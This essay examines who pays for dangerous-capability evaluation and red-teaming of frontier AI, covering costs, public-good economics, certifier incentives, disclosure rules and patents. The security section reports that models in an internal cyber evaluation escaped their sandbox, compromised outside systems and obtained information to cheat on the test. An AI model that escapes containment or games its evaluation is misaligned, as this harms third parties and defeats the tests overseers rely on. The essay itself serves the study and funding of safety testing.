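# Paying for Dangerous-Capability Evaluation and Red-Teaming of Frontier AI When the Results Are Not Sold

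## What these evaluations are, what they cost and why nobody buys the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. In red-teaming, a related practice, people deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Both focus on frontier models, the most capable current systems, which a few companies (the developers) train. Some evaluators work for the developer, while others belong to governments, nonprofits or security firms. A thorough evaluation can cost millions of dollars, yet almost nobody pays for the result itself. Most results appear free in a report or in the system card that a developer publishes with a new model, and some stay confidential for safety or commercial reasons. The money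 therefore has to come from someone who wants the evaluation done for a reason other than owning the result.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these evaluations as tests of what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. This is different from testing whether the model behaves as its makers intended, because a model that follows every instruction is still dangerous if its user wants to make a pathogen.

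In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) describes several ways to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The cheapest is a bank of questions that software marks automatically. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model, either going through the steps of a set scenario or seeing how far it will go toward an open-ended goal. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. AISI plans to start with automated tests, which take a few days. A worrying score triggers one or two weeks of manual work, then several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study.

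### From a threat to a written finding

One of the fullest public examples is a laboratory trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), addressed the threat that a person with almost no laboratory experience could use a chatbot to learn how to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. Testing this directly would create the danger, so the team chose five harmless stand-ins, including keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a non-pathogenic virus, and gave each a numerical pass mark. The tasks were not steps in a single biological process, so a participant who passed them all would not have made anything dangerous.

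The team recruited 153 novices. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on chatbots but no instruction in biology. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

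Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and its members tended to get further through the steps of every task. Hong and colleagues pooled the data in an after-the-fact statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

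That result is less reassuring than the headline suggests. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also old by now, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the ethical risks of publishing the paper and gave permission. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum (the developers' industry body) and the grantmaker Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the board. The funders advised on parts of the trial's design but had no authority over it.

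### What the money buys

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator that took part in it. METR says the main barrier to more trials is talent, especially people who can run operations, rather than cost. In a fundraising appeal, though, it described talent as partly a money problem. METR judges safety arguments that depend on how developers trained their models, so it needs staff who might otherwise work for those developers, and the "skyrocketing" pay they offer limits its recruiting. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since skilled people are scarce and the companies being tested set the pay for them.

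*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports pay data for experts who write and grade hard test questions. It uses records on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. On average, these people earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 percent for the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks, and near zero for routine tasks. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. These figures are premiums rather than dollar rates, they mix training work with evaluation, and they come from a company whose business is supplying such experts. The four fields also leave out virologists and offensive-security specialists,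 who are most needed for dangerous-capability tests and are presumably scarcer still.

Esposito and Zhang use the data to support a model of how tests wear out. A published score *s* equals the system's true quality *q*, plus a systematic bias *ξ*, plus noise *ε* divided by the test's validity *B*:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

As *B* falls, the score becomes noisier and less informative. Validity is a weighted sum over the questions in the test. A question adds most when its difficulty *θ* is close to *c*, the capability of the best current models, and it adds less the more its answers have leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. As *c* rises, old questions stop distinguishing good models from better ones, and someone has to buy new frontier questions at a price *C(c)*. Esposito and Zhang assume that this price rises at an increasing rate. The pay premiums are consistent with that assumption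 but do not show how fast the price rises. In the model, a private producer spends too little on validity because it captures only part of the benefit.

It is easy to see these evaluations wear out. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to complete and which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026) recounts that by July, one open model and four publicly released closed models had finished it, with the best closed model succeeding in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI now plans harder networks with active defenders, which will also have to be built.

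Computing is cheap by comparison, at least for a single model. AISI runs each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in its cyber suite five times, using up to 50 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per run. It put the average cost at around $10 a run and the maximum below $60. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites AISI's figure of about $80 for the best attempt at the simulated network by Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and notes that Mythos costs five times as much per token.

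The cost grows with the number of models, tasks and repeats. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of running one broad academic suite of 42 scenarios on 30 models at roughly $100,000. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, thought thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

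Limiting computing to save money also tends to make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including the cyber ones, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets.

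Human comparison groups cost much more. Participants in the Active Site trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay comes to about $450,000, nearly a quarter of the trial's cost. Computer-based studies can be smaller. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used 57 novices. But *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a Los Alamos study, found that even a pilot in a real laboratory can take months to plan and run.

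For software tasks, evaluators pay skilled people to attempt the same work as the model. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein guessed that these human baselines had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for METR's main task set, and possibly low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost more. As models manage longer tasks, the humans have to work longer too, and Rein expected weeks-long baselines to become "pretty expensive". METR acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because harsher tasks would make baselines more expensive. Apart from the cost, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities themselves as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving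 rapidly*.

Security is the hardest cost to estimate. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. An evaluator of such models has to build an environment that can contain them and then check that it does. When AISI red-teamed one of its own computing environments, an AI model found a serious way through its defences for under £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise used less than £1,000 in tokens. The larger expense was the time AISI's most experienced engineers spent separating the important reports from the noise.

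Developers usually give evaluators free access to their models, but evaluators still have to negotiate it. The access can be extensive. For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and one of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, warned in a call for proposals that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access and that rising security requirements would tighten them.

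The table combines these figures into a budget for testing one frontier model for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. The budget is illustrative because no evaluator has published its costs in this form.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial with novices | Active Site's total, from METR | $1,900,000 |
| Biology question set | METR's estimate for the Virology Capabilities Test | $400,000 |
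| Human baselines for software and cyber tasks | A round figure within Rein's range | $100,000 |
| Computing, capture-the-flag tasks | 71 tasks × 5 runs × $10 | $3,550 |
| Computing, simulated network | 10 attempts × $80 | $800 |
| Access to the model | Supplied free by the developer | $0 |
| Total | | about $2.4 million |

The total comes to $4.9 million if the question set is as expensive as LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, which METR estimates cost $2.9 million. That is still too low for a full programme, because it leaves out secure facilities, building the cyber tasks, and the salaries of the people who run the tests and interpret the results. But much of the spending would not recur for a second model. METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model for the participants to use is straightforward.

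### Findings, services and tools

An evaluator could charge for three things. The finding is the knowledge of whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. The service is the labour of testing, which a client can buy whether or not the result becomes public. The tools are the question sets, simulated networks and software that the evaluator makes in the process and can reuse.

Evaluators can sell services and tools, although some choose not to. METR stated in its appeal that it had never taken payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and METR released its own platform, Hawk, which at least one government unit uses. Question sets are harder to sell because they lose their value once they leak. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping live questions secret while publishing everything about how the test is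 governed.

The finding is much harder to sell, most obviously because it is published. Anyone can read the Active Site result, so nobody has a reason to buy it. An evaluator could limit its results to paying subscribers, but a warning that only subscribers receive does little for public safety.

Some details are dangerous to release to anyone, paying or not. AISI notes that identifying how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about attack routes and the people who might use them. But secrecy can also hide other motives. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed developers' biological tests, found many of the methods and results very opaque and doubted that concern about hazardous information fully explained this.

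Confidentiality terms also bind the evaluator. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. A rival would pay for that information, but an evaluator that sold it would not be given access again.

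Selling results would also make them harder to trust. AISI attributes the legitimacy of outside testing to independence and the absence of conflicts of interest. If an evaluator sold investors early access to bad results, for example, readers would have to wonder whether it had gone looking for them. Findings become outdated quickly, too. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, and developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

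### Who benefits and who could pay

Many parties benefit from a finding. The developer learns which safeguards to repair and gains outside support for its safety claims. Rival developers learn what a comparable model can do without paying to find out. Business customers can better decide what to buy and how closely to supervise it. Insurers can use the finding to judge what they are covering. Governments learn which threats to prepare for and whether their rules need changing. The public gains most if the finding prevents a disaster, though people will probably never know that it did.

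The possible payers overlap with that list only in part:

- The developer can pay its own staff to run the tests, or choose and pay an outside evaluator, including one whose staff work inside the company.
- Several developers can contribute to a pooled fund, from which a separate body selects and pays the evaluators.
- Foundations and individual donors can make grants, which Open Philanthropy expected to range from $200,000 to $5 million for evaluation projects in its 2025 call.
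- Governments can pay out of general taxation, as the UK does for AISI.
- A legislature can impose a levy, a compulsory charge on the industry that pays for its supervision.
- A regulator can charge fees for an operating licence, which a developer would need before training or releasing a model.
- Customers and insurers can commission tests of the models they mean to buy or cover.
- Developers and other evaluators can pay for a test licence to use an evaluator's questions or software, possibly with copyright or some other exclusive right behind it.

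## How economic theory explains underfunding and biased testing

Suppose an evaluation costs $3 million and its finding is worth $1 million to each of five parties: the developer, a rival developer, a large customer, an insurer and a government. The finding is worth $5 million to them together, so running the test would leave the group $2 million better off. But any one of them would lose $2 million by paying for it alone, so nobody runs the test unless they share the cost.

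An even split would cost each party $600,000 and leave each $400,000 ahead. But a published finding reaches everyone, including those who paid nothing. If four of the five agree to pay $750,000 each, they each gain $250,000, while the fifth gains the full $1 million by staying out, so each of the four would rather be the one who doesn't pay. Economists call such a finding a public good because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and the producer cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. Five parties might still strike a deal, perhaps through a pooled fund. A hundred million people who each valued the finding at five cents would also value it at $5 million in total, but nobody could collect the money without a tax.

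The alternative is to keep the finding private and sell it. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why this works badly for information of any kind. Passing information on costs almost nothing, so the best use of existing information is to give it to everyone free, but that leaves no reward for producing it. A seller who charges soon faces competition from the first customer, who can reproduce the information at little or no cost. Patents and similar rights help only in part, because using information tends to reveal it.

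Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. An evaluator that tells an insurer "we found a serious hazard in this model" has already given away much of what it hoped to sell. If the evaluator reveals nothing, the insurer can only judge the report by the average value of past reports. Suppose one report in fifty contains a warning worth $20 million to the insurer and the rest are worth nothing. The insurer would offer at most $400,000 for a sealed report, which is far less than the valuable one is worth and more than any of the others is worth.

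An evaluator can avoid this by selling its labour before anyone knows the result, as in commissioned testing. But the client can then influence what the evaluator tests and perhaps what it publishes. Arrow saw "a strong case for centralized decision making" when information costs money to pass on and buyers cannot judge it in advance.

Competing developers have some reason to share the work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls some research on assessing dangerous capabilities an "area of mutual interest", but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. Developers could therefore jointly pay for only part of the work as a public good.

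### The developer's decision to test

The developer is in the best position to use a finding, because it can fix the model before release. Whether it pays for the test depends on five quantities. Let *c* be the cost of the test, *p* the chance that it finds a hazard, *H* the harm that the finding would avert, *s* the share of that harm that the developer would bear, and *d* the cost of delaying the release. The developer gains from testing if

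p(sH − d) > c

and society gains if

p(H − d) > c

Suppose a $3 million test has a 2% chance of finding a hazard that would otherwise cause $10 billion of harm, and averting that harm requires a delay that costs the developer $400 million. The developer would bear 5% of the harm, or $500 million, so finding the hazard would save it $100 million after the cost of the delay. A 2% chance of saving $100 million is worth $2 million, which is less than the price of the test, so the developer does not buy it. For society, finding the hazard would save $9.6 billion after the cost of the delay, and a 2% chance of that is worth $192 million, or 64 times the price of the test.

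The figures are illustrative, and the calculation is greatly simplified. It assumes that the test catches every hazard and never raises a false alarm. It also assumes that an undetected hazard causes the full $10 billion of harm, that a delay prevents all of it, and that the delay costs society the same amount as it costs the developer. Finally, it assumes that the developer cares only about expected money, gets no benefit from a clean result, and would not otherwise discover the hazard in time.

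Large errors in these guesses would not change the result for society, because the test would still pay for itself with any *H* above $550 million, or any *p* above about 1 in 3,200. The developer's decision is much more sensitive to the guesses, since the developer would buy the test if *H* were above $11 billion or *p* above 3%. Nobody knows these numbers well. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of when to release AI models, describes translating benchmark capabilities into quantitative risk as an open problem. A developer that would rather not test can probably find defensible estimates that support its preference.

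The developer's share of the harm also determines whether it would act on the result. If that share is smaller than the cost of delay, the developer would release the model even after finding the hazard, so the test has no value to it.

| Share of harm the developer bears | Harm it bears | Would it delay after finding a hazard? | Value of the test to the developer | Does it pay $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
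| 3% | $300 million | No | $0 | No |
| 5% | $500 million | Yes | $2 million | No |
| 5.5% | $550 million | Yes | $3 million | Breaks even |
| 20% | $2 billion | Yes | $32 million | Yes |
| 100% | $10 billion | Yes | $192 million | Yes |

At a 5% share, a donor or government could get the test done by contributing a little over $1 million. At 3%, the developer would still release the dangerous model even if outside money paid for the whole test, unless publishing the results embarrassed it or a regulator stopped it.

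False alarms make this worse. Suppose the test still catches every real hazard but also flags 1% of safe models. Because real hazards are rare, only about 67% of alarms would be correct. A developer that bears 5% of the harm would ignore an alarm, because it would expect a delay to save it about $336 million but cost it $400 million. The delay would still be worthwhile for society, because it would avert about $6.7 billion of expected harm. Spending more to make the test accurate can therefore change whether a developer acts on an alarm.

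### Liability and insurance

The law can raise the developer's share of the damage by making the developer compensate victims. If courts would hold it responsible for 20% of the damage instead of 5%, the test becomes worth $32 million to it. But victims have to prove that the model contributed to their harm. If they have only a one-in-four chance of proving it, the developer's expected share falls back to 5% and it stops testing again. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so a start-up with $300 million in assets would never accept a $400 million delay to avoid a lawsuit, however large the damages.

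Insurance on its own weakens these incentives, although it is often proposed as a way to strengthen them. Suppose an insurer covers the developer's $500 million share. With a 2% chance of a loss, the insurer must charge a $10 million premium to cover its expected costs. If it charges the same premium whether or not the developer tests, testing saves the developer nothing. If it waives the premium for tested models, testing saves the developer $10 million but costs $3 million for the test plus an expected $8 million for delay, so the developer is still $1 million better off not testing. An insurer that prices the risk correctly therefore restores the incentive the developer had without insurance.

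Insurance gives a developer more reason to test when the law requires cover for losses larger than the developer could pay itself. Compulsory cover of $2 billion would cost $40 million for an untested model, while testing and the expected delay would cost $11 million. The insurer would also have a reason to demand a good test, or to commission one.

Arrow described the basic limit on all such arrangements, which insurers call the "moral factor". A fire insurance policy worth more than the building would encourage arson, and even a smaller policy makes the owner less careful. Insurers partly solve this with coinsurance, in which the customer bears some of the loss. But they find it hard to separate bad luck from the customer's decisions, so Arrow considered success in highly risky ventures "certainly uninsurable". Whether an AI model causes a disaster likewise depends on chance and the developer's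 choices.

Catastrophes are also too concentrated for ordinary insurance. An insurer that covers 100 unrelated risks of $100 million, each with a 2% chance of a loss per year, expects to pay $200 million a year, and in most years it pays fairly close to that. If it instead covers one $10 billion risk with the same 2% chance, its expected annual payment is the same, but on average once in fifty years it has to pay the full $10 billion. Adding customers may not help, because a single widely used model could lead many of them to file claims at once. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes, so they need good dangerous-capability evaluations to set prices. Insurance may increase demand for evaluations once they are informative enough, but insurers are unlikely to pay for the early work of making them informative.

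### How payment can change what a certifier reports

Economic theory gives several reasons to expect a less informative report when the developer pays for an outside test. Most of the theory concerns certifiers, businesses that inspect a product and vouch for its quality. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier with no competitors and found that, in a range of settings, it does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

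A simplified example shows how a certifier can charge high fees while revealing little. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and only the sellers know what their products are worth. The certifier offers a certificate to any product that is not worthless. Buyers assume that a product without one is worthless, so every seller needs the certificate. Certified products sell for their average value of $50, and the certifier can take nearly all of that as its fee. If it revealed exact values instead, sellers of poor products would not pay to be certified. Its most profitable fee would then be $25, and only the better half of sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn $12.50 per seller when averaged over all sellers.

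*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that Lizzeri's result holds even when bribery is possible, because a seller has no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals almost nothing. The result changes when producers choose the quality of their products, because they then need some prospect of recognition to invest in quality. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds, in a related model, that a certifier leads the seller to improve its product, but by less than if buyers could see the quality themselves.

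Coarse reports are common. Harbaugh and Rasmusen observe in *Coarse Grades* that product certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The AI equivalent would be a statement that a model falls below a danger threshold, without giving the margin. There can be good security reasons to withhold that detail, and Lizzeri's explanation applies only to evaluators that sell their verdicts for profit. But a reader who sees only "pass" cannot tell whether the detail was withheld for security or for profit.

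Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but this depends on the certifiers deciding what to reveal. If the client decides, competition gives it more chances to find a favourable result. Suppose each evaluator wrongly passes an unsafe model 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer that hires three evaluators and chooses which report to publish will have at least one pass 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). With five evaluators, the figure is 83%. If the developer had to publish all three reports, an unsafe model would show three passes only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). In practice, evaluators often use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes, so extra tests would help both the developer and the reader less than in this example.

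Economists call this ratings shopping, after the credit-rating agencies that companies pay to assess their bonds. Skreta and Veldkamp modeled it in 2009 with honest agencies, according to Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro. Shopping still works in that model because noisy assessments give a bond's issuer a wider choice of ratings, and naive investors do not take this into account. *The Credit Ratings Game*, by Bolton and colleagues (2012), adds agencies that may inflate their ratings.

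In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency posts a fee, gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Some investors understand these incentives, while others trust whatever rating they see. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency is more likely to inflate ratings when many investors are trusting, when it expects little damage to its reputation, or when the issuer is a large or repeat customer. Under a broad range of assumptions, two agencies produce a less efficient market than one, because the harm from issuers shopping for favorable ratings outweighs the benefit of a second opinion.

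These models describe the bond market, but some of their conditions also hold in AI. With only a few frontier developers, each would be a large repeat customer, and an evaluator that displeases one may lose its access as well as its fee. Reputation is probably a weaker restraint than in finance, where defaults regularly expose bad ratings. If an unsafe AI model has a 1-in-20 chance of causing visible harm, an evaluator whose reputation is worth less than $60 million would gain more, on average, than it lost by approving the model to win a $3 million contract. However, the economic models leave out that many evaluators care about preventing harm for its own sake.

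A form of shopping for good results has already occurred on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard website that ranks AI models by users' preferences. Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models there before releasing Llama 4, according to research by Singh and colleagues cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). In Singh and colleagues' simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. Because the leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, the case is evidence about developers' incentives and not about dangerous-capability tests.

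Bolton and colleagues analysed a reform that requires issuers to pay rating agencies upfront, whatever the rating. In their model, this removes an agency's incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for the best rating unless every rating they commission must be published. Guaranteed payment may also make an agency lazy, so they suggest oversight of its methods. Even with these rules, an issuer could sound out agencies informally before commissioning a rating. The equivalent rules for AI would be to pay evaluators in advance, register each test before it starts and publish all results that are safe to publish.

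Stahl and Strausz (2017) are more favourable to payment by the seller. In their analysis, a certifier earns more by serving sellers than buyers, and this also makes the market more transparent, because buyers think worse of a product without a certificate. They conclude that regulators need not intervene over which side pays. Their argument seems most persuasive when everyone knows that a test was available. If a developer can quietly discard a bad report, outsiders can infer much less from the absence of one.

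### When developers will disclose voluntarily

The main theoretical argument against compulsory disclosure also rests on the idea that silence looks bad. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out in separate papers in 1981. If four developers have models that would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a trusted safety test, and none of them publishes, customers assume that each model is average, at 60. The developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 40 for the remaining two, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. Only the worst developer stays silent, and everyone can infer its score. Harbaugh and To call this the standard "unraveling" result, but add that in practice people and firms often do not disclose. Why they do not is one of the main theoretical questions in Dranove and Jin's review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010).

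Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* that the unravelling argument relies on sellers already knowing the quality of their products. A developer that has not run an expensive test does not know its score. Its silence might mean a bad result or no result, and customers who cannot tell the difference will punish it less severely. Unravelling also requires customers to notice missing results, be able to compare the ones they see, and care about them. Someone who buys a coding assistant may not mind much whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because most of that harm would fall on other people.

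Compulsory disclosure would reveal what developers know, but it can also discourage them from investigating risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) showed that firms acquire more information about risks when they may keep unfavourable results private, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall. The same holds if firms are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which makes firms pay for harm regardless of care, they are indifferent about revealing the risk, and the two disclosure rules work equally well.

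The developer's calculation above shows why a disclosure rule can have this effect. A developer that bears 3% of the harm and may stay silent is indifferent to a free test, because it would ignore a bad result. If it had to publish the result, and publication forced a delay, the test would cost it an expected $2 million even if someone else paid the evaluator, so it would prefer not to test. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found the same tension in enforcement, where stricter monitoring reduces selective reporting but leads firms to search for less information. A duty to publish would therefore work better with a duty to test, or with an evaluator that does not need the developer's consent.

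Developers also have to consider their rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which may lead a rival to speed up its research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they warn less often. In Ding's main numerical example, 18% of the advanced laboratories with proof of a hazard publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

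In this model, paying developers to publish warnings can increase accident risk. When Ding raises the reward, the shares of the two kinds of laboratory that publish rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and accident risk is higher than if nobody could issue one. Adding a confidential way to warn defenders works much better. At the original reward, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and nearly a third of each kind of laboratory reports its evidence, either publicly or confidentially. The reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as without the confidential option. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from data on real companies, but they suggest that a funder should be careful about rewarding public warnings alone. Ding also recommends that an oversight body or third-party evaluator hold confidential, compulsory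 records of evaluations, so that someone can check which findings developers leave out.

### Alarming results as publicity

A warning can also help the developer that issues it. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding recounts. The policy writer Anton Leicht had made a broader version of this argument in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, around the time of OpenAI's o1 model. Evidence that a model can plan, scheme or help with cyberattacks suggests that it is powerful, which helps a company that wants to persuade people it is close to human-level AI. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards.

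Leicht thinks this pushes evaluators towards dramatic tests of what a model can do and away from tests of how often it would do it. A headline about a model that schemes works almost as well if the behaviour appears in 1% of trials as in 50%, so measuring the rate carefully brings little public reward. Leicht argues from incentives and does not count which tests developers fund or promote. But the incentive could easily be large enough to matter. In the earlier example, the developer would pay for the test if publicity were worth a little over $50 million per hazard found. This would be a benefit of publicity, though it would favour impressive hazards over dull ones and findings that the company could announce alongside a fix.

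Revealing a lead that attracts investors also alerts competitors, so a developer has reason both to publish a finding and to withhold it. The developer may weigh these reasons differently for each finding, but either way, what the public hears does not depend only on how serious the danger is.

Leicht also sees a conflict of interest among donors. Some of the same funders support both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so the campaigners can appear to be seeking work for their sister organisations. Leicht proposes that evaluators become more conventional businesses, less attached to a cause, and that government institutes and civil-society groups with no stake in the industry hire them. This would separate the case for requiring tests from the income of those who run them, but someone would still have to fund the institutes and civil-society groups.

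Alarming results may also lose their force if developers repeatedly release the models anyway and no disaster occurs. Leicht expects opponents of regulation to cite this as a reason to ignore the next warning. Leicht therefore calls for each evaluation to be followed by a recommendation about release, from the evaluator or some neutral body, and for a clear statement of whether the concern is about the current model or future ones.

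Dave and colleagues built a simulation of how these parties respond to test results. It contains six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models play the developers, funders and regulator, and make monthly decisions over 40 rounds. Fixed rules govern the customers and the media. Funders put money into developers with high scores, and developers shift their research towards whatever seems to raise their scores. The regulator sees only public information such as scores and incidents. The researchers measured the gap between each published score and how well the developer's model served the customers who cared about the kind of ability being scored.

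In the simulation, keeping test questions and scoring weights private, a common defence against developers who train for the test, narrowed this gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three was a clinical reasoning test meant mainly to measure medical knowledge. The private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which developers had already improved because other tests rewarded it, so scores rose although the models were no better for doctors. An evaluator that spends money on secrecy may therefore not get a more accurate test.

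The researchers also tried a version in which the evaluator sells its services to the developers. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and have only the best score count, and paying developers got early information about new tests. In both runs that used language models, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly and developers put a little less of their budgets into safety. Market concentration fell in these two runs but rose in a larger set of runs that used simple rules instead of language models, so the effect on competition was unclear. Dave and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for others to test. They also leave out the internal danger tests that developers use to decide whether to release a model, where an evaluator's findings could matter more than on a public leaderboard.

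## What exclusive rights and test licences can pay for and protect

An evaluator that does not want to depend on donors or the companies it tests could try to own part of its work and charge others to use it. Patents, copyright, the EU's database right and trade secrecy all give some power to exclude others from using the methods, questions, software and data collections around a finding, but none gives ownership of the finding itself. They therefore raise money only when somebody wants to reuse those things.

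### Patents

A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the filing date. The holder can license the invention for a fee or sue anyone who uses it without permission, even someone who came up with it independently. In exchange, the holder must publish enough detail for a specialist to reproduce the invention.

Testing methods are hard to patent in the US because of the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*. The Court invalidated Alice Corporation's patents on using a computer as an intermediary to reduce the risk that one side of a financial deal would not pay. Under the Court's test, a patent directed to an abstract idea is valid only if it adds an "inventive concept", and carrying out the idea on an ordinary computer does not qualify. A patent on asking a model 200 questions about pathogens, marking the answers and comparing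 the score with a danger threshold would probably fail. A new way of isolating a model during a cyber test would have a better chance, because it could improve how the computer system itself works.

Patents also take a long time to obtain, often two years or more, whereas several models completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network within about three months of the first.

A patent could harm safety for longer than it brings in income. Its holder could stop other evaluators from repeating the test, and a developer could buy the patent for that purpose. Even university researchers would have little protection in the US. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the experimental-use exemption does not cover work that furthers an institution's legitimate business, which for a university includes research.

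### Copyright and the database right

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a test question, draws a diagram for it or writes the code that marks the answers. The owner can charge others to copy the material. The maker of the SAT, an American university admissions test, has used copyright against a coaching company that copied its questions. But copyright covers only the expression, so anyone may write new questions about the same laboratory skill. That limits the owner's income and the harm to other evaluators, who can still run a similar test if they can pay experts to write it.

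Copyright does not cover factual findings, however much they cost. In the leading US case, *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the telephone directory publisher Feist copied listings from Rural Telephone Service after Rural refused to license them. The Supreme Court found no infringement, because names and telephone numbers are facts and the work of collecting them does not turn them into property. By the same reasoning, nobody owns the fact that 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial, even though the trial cost $1.9 million. Active Site can own the wording of its paper, but a newspaper or a rival evaluator can repeat the numbers without paying.

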